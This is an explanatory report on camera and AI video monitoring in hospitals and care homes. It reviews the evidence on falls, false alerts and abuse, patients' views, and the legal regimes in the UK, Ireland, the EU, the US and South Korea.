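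If camera monitoring reduces falls, the usual explanation is that the software notices someone getting out of bed and a nurse arrives before they fall. Pressure sensors in beds and chairs can raise the same alarm without taking a picture, and researchers have tested them in large randomised trials. In an American trial of 16 hospital units with more than 27,000 patients, Shorr and colleagues (2012) found that persuading nurses to use bed alarms far more often did not reduce falls. Sahota and colleagues (2014) gave bed and chair sensors to about half of 1,839 patients on wards for older people in an English hospital, and found no significant reduction in bedside falls.

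These trials give reason to doubt that alerts alone prevent many falls, perhaps because a frail person can fall within seconds of standing up. A camera may do better than a pressure sensor, since a nurse can look at the picture before deciding whether to hurry over. But nobody seems to have shown this in a comparable trial.

American hospitals have a longer history of using video to prevent falls, often with one person watching several patients on a screen. *Watching without walls*, a review of these "electronic sitters", found that only two of its studies had a comparison group from the same period. Hospitals tend to introduce such schemes after an unusually high number of falls, so the number would probably have decreased anyway. Some also changed medication or made hourly rounds at the same time, so it is hard to tell what helped.

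Software doesn't clearly improve on this. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* compared hospital patients under AI-assisted monitoring with matched patients who had none. Injuries from falls were more common with monitoring, at 0.359 per 1,000 patient-days against 0.257, although the difference could easily be due to chance. With monitoring, 35% of falls caused an injury, compared with 20% without. Dividing the injury rates by those shares gives about 1.0 falls per 1,000 patient-days with monitoring and 1.3 without. Monitored patients may therefore have fallen less often but been injured more often. The groups also differed in their risk of falling, and the researchers had no data on how quickly nurses responded.

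Cameras can also help after a fall. In 2016, Bayen and colleagues filmed residents of a Californian dementia-care home for three months and let staff watch the footage of each fall. The cameras captured 16 falls, and staff could see what had caused them and change the room or the resident's care. There were fewer falls in the last month, but three months in one home is too little to tell whether this was more than luck. One of the researchers had also founded SafelyYou, which now sells a system like this. The idea is still promising, because residents with dementia often can't say how they fell.

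### Six hundred alerts for each fall

Falls are rare relative to the hours of monitoring, so even fairly accurate software can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a care home has 40 residents and the software raises two false alerts per resident each night. Over 30 nights, that makes 40 × 2 × 30 = 2,400 false alerts. If the residents have four falls in that time and the software detects them all, only four of the 2,404 alerts, or one in 601, are real.

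If each alert opens a 15-second view, staff watch residents' bedrooms for ten hours in total, and only one minute of that is for actual falls. Each resident appears on the screen 60 times a month without having fallen. False alerts intrude on residents' privacy, although they are usually treated only as a nuisance for staff. The table shows how much less intrusion there would be with better software.

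| False alerts per resident each night | Needless alerts in 30 nights | Alerts for each real fall | Bedroom video opened needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,400 | 601 | 10 hours |
| 0.5 | 600 | 151 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1 | 120 | 31 | 30 minutes |
| 0.01 | 12 | 4 | 3 minutes |

A home could also show staff only a silhouette, or alert them only after someone has been on the floor for 30 seconds. The delay would remove many false alerts caused by people bending down or kneeling. It would matter little to a resident who might otherwise lie there until morning, though the alert would come too late to prevent the fall.

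In 2021 and 2022, South Australia ran a year-long trial of AI cameras in two care homes. The cameras were supposed to alert staff to events such as falls and calls for help, but the system raised more than 12,000 false alerts. The consultancy PwC, which evaluated the trial, found that the false alerts overwhelmed staff, that staff failed to respond to at least one real fall, and that the system never became acceptably accurate.

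That is about 33 false alerts a day, or 16 or 17 per home, far fewer than the 80 a night in the example. Staff evidently stop responding well before false alerts reach that level. Fall-detection software has probably improved since 2022, but a home considering a camera should still ask for the number of false alerts per resident each night, measured in a real home, because a supplier can truthfully claim to detect 99% of falls even if almost every alert is false.

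### Abuse

A camera can prove abuse or neglect that nobody would otherwise have believed. The footage from the Northern Ireland care home contradicted the home's written records, and Jean Peters's camera showed staff leaving her mother unchanged for hours. These cases are good evidence that cameras can detect mistreatment, but they don't show how often, because families whose cameras record nothing unusual rarely make the news.

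No controlled study seems to have tested whether cameras reduce abuse in care homes. Such a study would be difficult to run because cameras could increase the number of recorded cases while reducing the real number. Researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on the cameras, such as unexplained injuries that doctors find. A home that wants to film every resident for years needs such a study to justify it, but a family with a specific suspicion doesn't need one to justify a few weeks of recording.

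Deterring abuse and detecting it also call for different cameras. A camera deters staff only if they know about it, but staff who know about it can mistreat a resident where it doesn't reach, such as in the bathroom. A hidden camera avoids that problem but doesn't deter anyone. Fall-detection software doesn't flag mistreatment, so a home that buys it shouldn't tell families that it protects residents from abuse.

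### What patients and residents accept

*A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology* (Dewa, Broyd and colleagues, 2023), the interview study that Griffiths and colleagues rated as high quality, reports interviews with staff and patients at Broadmoor about Oxevision. Both groups generally found it acceptable, although many patients thought it intrusive. Most patients preferred it to physical checks, which disturbed their sleep. They particularly disliked Oxevision when they got physical checks as well, as they would in the many trusts that say the camera doesn't replace visits. The patients had no choice about being observed, so they were comparing two kinds of monitoring.

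Porter and Edwards, in *Surveillance is not safety*, responded as survivors of mental health services. They welcomed research into patients' views, but said the paper had significant omissions about whether Oxevision is safe and legal. The published reply by Dewa and colleagues shows what else they disputed:

- Porter and Edwards said the researchers hadn't sought ethical approval. Dewa and colleagues replied that they had, but that the Health Research Authority's decision tool classed the work as a service evaluation, which isn't research. All participants gave informed consent.
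- Staff had told the researchers that they reassured patients that the camera wasn't recording all the time. The critics said this misrepresented the system. Dewa and colleagues answered that they had to report what staff told them, and that their paper had called for better education about the camera.
- The critics objected to a proposed trial of cameras in place of physical checks. Dewa and colleagues said they had only suggested a pilot study comparing the cameras with and without those checks.

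The second point matters most for interpreting the results, because staff who gave that reassurance were wrong about a system that films continuously. Some patients may therefore have accepted a camera they thought was less intrusive than it was. NSUN similarly argues that many patients who find the system reassuring overestimate what it can do. A patient who believes that a nurse is always watching might reasonably feel safe, but would probably feel less safe on learning that staff may mute the alerts.

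Some patients find the camera itself harmful. In *Is it safe?*, a former patient called Sophina told Democracy for Sale that the camera was the first thing she saw on waking and the last before sleeping, and that it kept her "in a constant state of hypervigilance", too scared to sleep properly. But Malcolm and colleagues cite research in which patients said they slept better and had more privacy because staff came in less often. Both effects are plausible, and an average across a ward could hide the patients who are badly affected.

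Older people, whether at home or in care, also differ in what they will accept. The Californian home had cameras in only ten of its 40 private bedrooms, those where the resident and family had agreed, although the researchers may not have wanted to film all 40. In an American online survey, Beach and colleagues (2009) found that people with disabilities were more willing than others to have information about their health and daily lives recorded and shared, so healthy adults' answers may be a poor guide to what frail residents want.

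The type of picture can affect people's privacy concerns as much as the presence of a camera. Demiris and colleagues (2009) showed silhouettes to small focus groups of older Americans, who had few of the concerns they had about ordinary video but still wanted to control who could see the images. This supports using silhouettes for fall alerts, though people might feel less comfortable if they knew that software can often recognise someone from an outline.

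## What regulators require of hospitals and care homes

Hospitals and care homes in the UK and Ireland don't normally need a regulator's approval before they switch on a bedroom camera. They have to decide whether the law allows it, record their reasons and show them to an inspector who asks. In England, the Information Commission oversees the use of personal data and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) oversees care. The other parts of the UK have their own care regulators. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission oversees the use of personal data, the Mental Health Commission inspects psychiatric units, and the Health Information and Quality Authority inspects nursing homes and disability centres.

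### Purpose and legal ground

The Data Protection Commission's *Guidance on the Use of CCTV in Residential Care Settings* (2026) requires Irish providers to document a specific purpose before they start filming, and bars them from adopting CCTV as a "routine, precautionary, or convenience-based measure". That seems to rule out filming every bedroom in case someone falls, though a home might be able to justify a camera for one resident who keeps falling at night.

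CQC is more neutral. It neither recommends nor prohibits cameras but expects providers to justify and document the decision, according to *CCTV in care homes*, an article on a British care-home directory. The Information Commissioner's guidance on video surveillance, which predates the new Information Commission, also requires a specific purpose. It says a camera isn't justified just because it is possible, affordable or popular.

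The stated purpose also limits how the home can use the camera later. If it installs a camera to detect falls at night, it has little reason to leave the camera on during the day. It would also need a new justification to use the recordings to check how long staff spend in the room.

The provider also needs a legal ground for processing the footage. The Data Protection Commission considers consent generally inappropriate in residential care because of the imbalance of power, and expects most providers to rely on a public task, legitimate interests or vital interests. A legitimate interest must be real and current, not speculative. Vital interests mostly cover emergencies, so they are a poor basis for running a camera every night.

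In England, HCPA's *Updated guidance on CCTV surveillance cameras in care settings*, written for care providers, calls for a capacity assessment and a best-interests decision for each person who can't consent. This is consistent with the Irish guidance, because the Irish regulator uses "consent" to mean a legal ground for using data, while HCPA uses it to mean agreement to the care itself. A manager who read only the Irish guidance might wrongly conclude that nobody has to ask the resident, and one who read only HCPA's might think a signed form settles the data protection question.

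### Necessity and Article 8

The Data Protection Commission requires that cameras address a real and specific problem that the provider can't reasonably solve in a less intrusive way, such as with more staff, different supervision, alarms or training. A belief that cameras would be helpful or reassuring is not enough. If cameras are necessary, the provider should use as few as possible and limit where and when they film. The threshold for using them in bedrooms and bathrooms is "extremely high".

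Public bodies also have to meet the similar test in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. British courts ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the effect on the person. If a council-run home wants to film a resident who has fallen twice at night, preventing another injury is clearly an important enough aim. The home would find it harder to show that filming serves that aim, because there is little good evidence that cameras reduce falls. It would also have to explain why a bed sensor or an extra check at 3 a.m. wouldn't be enough.

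The interference also needs a clear basis in law. In *Gorlov and Others v Russia* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that constant camera surveillance of prisoners in their cells violated Article 8 because Russian law didn't define the authorities' powers clearly enough. A detained psychiatric patient could make a similar argument against a trust whose only authority for using a camera was its own procedure. The argument is weaker if the patient can refuse the camera.

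In the UK, whether a resident of a private care home can rely on Article 8 against the home depends on who arranges or pays for their care. The Care Act 2014 treats a private provider as a public body if a council does either. Residents who arrange and pay for their own care have no such claim against the home, even if it uses the same cameras, though data protection law protects both groups.

### The impact assessment

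The provider then has to record this reasoning in a data protection impact assessment. The Data Protection Commission says CCTV in residential care will almost always require one, and suggests consulting residents, their advocates and staff. The provider may conclude from the assessment that it should not install the camera. If it wants to go ahead despite a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the data protection regulator first. In England, CQC expects providers to explain in the assessment why they use CCTV.

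A vision-based monitoring system needs a broader assessment than ordinary CCTV. The assessment should also cover what the software infers, how often it raises false alerts, and which of the supplier's employees can log in.

Sweden's data protection authority enforced these duties in 2020, when it fined the social welfare board of Gnosjö, a small municipality, 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) for filming a resident in the bedroom of a home for people with disabilities. The board had no valid legal ground for the camera, had not carried out an impact assessment and had not given proper information about the filming. The case shows that providing care does not by itself entitle a public body to film someone in bed.

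### Signs, hidden cameras and live pictures

People should normally learn about a camera before they enter the area it covers. The Data Protection Commission wants signs to show which organisation is responsible and how to find out more. Because many residents can't read or understand a sign, providers should also tell them, in a form they can understand, why the camera is there, who can see the footage and how long it will be kept.

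CQC's *Using surveillance in your care service* requires providers to tell everyone affected by the surveillance, and says they may sometimes need consent. Hidden cameras are likely to be appropriate only in rare circumstances, for a short time and a pressing reason, such as investigating a specific allegation. CQC can't authorise providers to hide cameras in the residential areas of their service.

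In its guidance, Ireland's Data Protection Commission says that watching a live feed without recording it "does not involve the processing of personal data", and that data protection law therefore does not apply. But its glossary defines processing to include collecting, consulting and transmitting data, all of which seem to happen when a camera sends a picture to the nurses' office. The European Data Protection Board discusses live monitoring alongside recording in its guidelines on video devices, and warns that live monitoring can sometimes be more intrusive.

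Relying on the Irish view would be risky for a home, particularly if it uses software to analyse the video. Even if the software saves no pictures, any log it keeps of when the occupant of room 6 got out of bed is stored personal data. The Commission still recommends training and access limits for live feeds, but a resident might find it hard to complain if a home ignored these recommendations, because the Commission thinks the law doesn't require them.

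### Reviews and requests for footage

The Data Protection Commission says that filming "must stop immediately" if the original reason for it no longer applies. A home that installed a camera because a resident kept getting up at night should remove it once she can no longer get out of bed. The home would miss this change if it only reviewed the system once a year, so it has to review each resident's camera separately. In *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, CQC already expects the same of psychiatric wards.

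When residents ask for copies of footage, the provider must consider whether releasing the video would harm the rights of other people in it. Irish rules from 2022 also let a provider withhold health data, including footage, if seeing it would seriously harm the person's physical or mental health. The provider must then explain the restriction and tell the person they can complain to the regulator. The 2022 rules could spare a patient from watching their own suicide attempt, but they also let a hospital withhold video of its staff restraining the patient.

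### When an English provider breaks the rules

The Information Commission can order a provider to stop filming, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. CQC enforces the care regulations. Family Action's *The Use of Surveillance Technology* (2024) lists seven that are relevant to surveillance, including those on dignity, consent, safeguarding and staffing. CQC can prosecute a provider for breaching the regulation on consent, but for a breach of the one on dignity it can only take other action, such as imposing conditions on the provider's registration.

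A patient can also complain to the health ombudsman after using the provider's own complaints process. In April 2026 the ombudsman partly upheld a complaint by Miss B about the lack of consent for contactless monitoring at the Essex trust. According to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, the ombudsman found that the trust had not followed national guidelines and that its lack of transparency had worsened her anxiety. The trust apologised and said it was changing how it obtained consent. The ombudsman can recommend a remedy but can't order the trust to turn off its cameras.

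When providers discover that a family has been filming, CQC's *Surveillance equipment placed by people in your care or their relatives* tells them to respond as they would to any other concern about care. They must not put the resident or family at a disadvantage, even if the camera breaches the home's contract. England therefore has some protection against retaliation but lacks the detailed consent rules of Illinois and other American states.

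### Ireland's code for mental health services

Ireland's Mental Health Commission has written a code of practice on digital monitoring technologies that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Michael (2026), in *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used*, reports that services must carry out an impact assessment before introducing new technology and review everything they already use. They also have to declare any CCTV in bedrooms and bathrooms. The Inspector of Mental Health Services will check whether they comply.

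The duty to review existing cameras may matter more than the duty to assess new ones, because a ward may have had cameras for years without anyone assessing whether it needed them. The code could also cover much more than cameras. The Echo's report on the consultation that preceded the code lists body-worn cameras, infrared cameras, sensors, alarms and GPS trackers as examples of surveillance technology. Irish codes of practice on mental health are generally not binding in themselves, but the Commission can consider a service's failure to follow one when it inspects.

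Irish psychiatric units already had binding rules on cameras under the *Mental Health Act 2001 (Approved Centres) Regulations 2006*. The regulations allow a camera for observing a patient only if it can't record, and require staff to stop using it if the patient starts to act in a way that compromises their dignity. They also protect the privacy of residents' visits as far as practicable.

These rules would prevent a unit from storing clear video for 24 hours, as Oxevision does. But if the Data Protection Commission is right about live feeds, a camera that can't record falls outside data protection law. The patient would then depend on the Mental Health Commission for protection.

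### Software that scores pain

The British government's September 2026 guidance on AI in adult social care covers software that checks a person's face for signs of pain. The Department of Health and Social Care considers this software particularly useful for people who can't say they are in pain or are reluctant to. According to NHS England, a carer using one product, PainChek, films the person's face for three seconds with a phone app, which detects tiny movements associated with pain. The carer then fills in a checklist of other signs, and the app combines both to rate the pain as none, mild, moderate or severe.

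The Department calls this facial recognition, which is misleading because the software doesn't need to identify the person. The score it produces is still health data. A three-second video that a carer takes at the bedside is much easier to justify than a fixed camera that scores a resident's face all night.

In a case study of a care home called Orchard, CQC describes how staff discussed the technology with families and health professionals and explained it to the person they were assessing. At first the home didn't record residents' feedback, which is a significant gap because the tool is meant to help people who struggle to communicate.

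Noimann-Zander (2026), in *When healthcare AI infers distress, providers need rules*, argues that health records should separate what a sensor observed, what the software inferred and what a clinician concluded. She runs a technology company, but the Information Commissioner, whose guidance she cites, also advises that records should distinguish statistical guesses from facts. If a resident's notes say only "moderate pain", a doctor may increase the resident's painkillers without realising that the software based this rating partly on three seconds of grimacing.

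Some of the Department's guidance is too enthusiastic. It describes AI sensors as able to "think independently" much like a human, which does not help a manager who needs to know how many falls the sensors miss. It also links to a case study that credits an optical sensor with an 84% drop in falls at one care home. This is weak evidence because it is a before-and-after comparison from a single home. The advice may well change, as the Department is funding work to inform future guidance. As part of that work, *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions with suppliers, councils and care organisations in July and August 2026.

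### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the rules for a camera depend heavily on what its software infers. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital therefore can't use AI on ward camera footage to infer whether its nurses are bored or irritable. The European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly, so it doesn't cover general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout.

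The ban protects workers but not other people in a workplace. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a call centre, which may not track its employees' emotions but isn't banned from tracking its customers'. By the same reasoning, a hospital may be able to use software that detects distress in patients, though other duties apply.

Pain seems to fall outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Recital 18 gives happiness, sadness, anger and shame as examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. It also excludes software that only detects an obvious expression or movement, such as a frown, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion, such as sadness.

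Distress is harder to classify because it can be physical, emotional or both. A supplier might be able to avoid the stricter rules by changing the label on its alert from "distressed" to "possible pain", without changing the software. Recitals help courts interpret the law but aren't binding, so a court could disregard the label.

The Act classes several uses that could involve care-setting cameras as high-risk:

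- recognising emotions, where the Act doesn't ban it
- identifying people remotely by their face or other biometric data, but not merely confirming that someone is who they claim to be
- monitoring and evaluating workers' performance or behaviour
- serving as a medical device, or as its safety component, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale

Software that measures pulse and breathing for medical purposes will often belong to the last group. A simple fall detector may not belong to any of them, even if it films someone's bedroom day and night. The Act's categories depend on what the software does with the picture, so they are a poor guide to how intrusive the camera is.

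Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and document how the system works. Hospitals and homes that use one must assign trained people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also tell workers before using it in the workplace. Public bodies must assess how some high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the first three groups on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless the supplier significantly changes their design, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The duty to tell people that emotion-recognition software is analysing them was not postponed and has applied since August 2026.

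### Federal rules in the United States

A hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65, must respect each patient's "right to personal privacy". The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, tells inspectors that a hospital may monitor patients on general and intensive care wards by live video if there is a clinical need, the patient or their representative knows about it, and visitors can't easily see the screen. The hospital needs consent to record a patient's treatment.

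A hospital that uses software to detect falls but saves no video can therefore probably tell patients about it instead of asking for their consent. CMS wrote these instructions with a nurse watching a monitor in mind, and it is less clear how they apply to software that analyses every movement and saves a chart. If a hospital restrains and secludes a patient at the same time, federal rules require continuous monitoring, either in person or by trained staff nearby who use both video and sound.

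Federal regulation requires nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid payments to protect residents' privacy in their accommodation, medical treatment, personal care, visits and phone calls. The regulation doesn't mention cameras or entitle residents to a private room. State inspectors check compliance on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which can fine a nursing home or stop paying it. Assisted-living residents have no equivalent federal right, so their privacy depends mostly on state law.

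HIPAA's security rule covers electronic identifiable health information, which would include a hospital's stored patient video. The hospital must analyse the security risks, give each user a unique identity, record activity in the system and sign a contract with any supplier that handles the data. Encryption is not always compulsory, but a hospital that doesn't use it must document why and use a reasonable alternative. Oxevision's shared tablets can open clear video of a bedroom without a login, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule on unique identities.

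The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, enforces HIPAA. The analysis HIPAA requires is much narrower than a European impact assessment. It covers whether the data are secure but not whether the hospital should have collected them, so a hospital could pass even if no patient needed the camera.

### South Korea's mandates

South Korea's legislature passed a law requiring operating-room cameras in 2021, after scandals in which unqualified people had operated on unconscious patients. A hospital can refuse a patient's request to record an operation in some cases, such as an emergency or when filming would seriously interfere with the training of junior doctors. It can record sound only if the patient and the staff agree.

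The hospital may show the recording to the police, a court or the state's medical mediation agency on request. It may show it to anyone else, including the patient, only if everyone who appears in it consents, so a surgeon can stop a patient from seeing their own operation unless one of those bodies gets involved. The hospital only has to keep the recording for 30 days unless someone asks for longer, so a patient who is slow to suspect a mistake may lose the evidence.

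Care homes have had to install cameras since 2023, mainly to prevent and investigate abuse. Under the consent rules described earlier, any occupant of a bedroom can refuse a camera there, but one resident's objection is not enough to stop cameras in corridors and living rooms.

South Korea's general data protection law bans fixed cameras from recording sound. It also bans cameras in places such as toilets and changing rooms, except in prisons and psychiatric institutions, so psychiatric patients get less protection than other patients. Irish rules, by contrast, ban any recording by cameras used to observe psychiatric patients.

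### The regimes compared

The table summarises the main rules for cameras that a hospital or care home installs itself.

| Regime | Cameras in bedrooms | Agreement or notice | Assessment before use | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Allowed if the provider can justify them | Consent or a best-interests decision for care, plus notice | Data protection impact assessment | Information Commission, CQC |
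| Ireland | Generally not allowed, with an extremely high threshold for exceptions | Notice, with consent rarely a suitable ground for using the data | Data protection impact assessment in almost all cases | Data Protection Commission and the care regulators |
| EU AI Act | No specific rule | Notice of emotion recognition | Rights assessment by public bodies for some high-risk systems, from December 2027 | National authorities |
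| US federal law | Live monitoring allowed in hospitals if clinically needed, with no specific rule for nursing homes | Notice of live monitoring in hospitals, and consent to record treatment | Analysis of security risks only | CMS, Office for Civil Rights |
| South Korea | Allowed in care homes if every occupant or guardian agrees | Consent in bedrooms, notice in shared areas | Not required of most private homes | Health ministry, local governments, data protection regulator |

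None of these regimes specifies how well a monitoring system must work before a provider can call it necessary. A European regulator could decide that a fall detector with 600 alerts for each real fall fails the necessity test, but none has published a threshold that a home could compare with its supplier's figures. CMS's "clinical need" requirement is equally vague. In South Korea, a home doesn't have to show that its cameras reduce abuse, because the law requires it to have them.

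The rules are also unclear about software that analyses video and immediately deletes it. Irish and American regulators both distinguish watching from recording, which made sense when watching left no record except what a nurse remembered. A program that deletes every frame but keeps a minute-by-minute account of a resident's night falls somewhere between the two.
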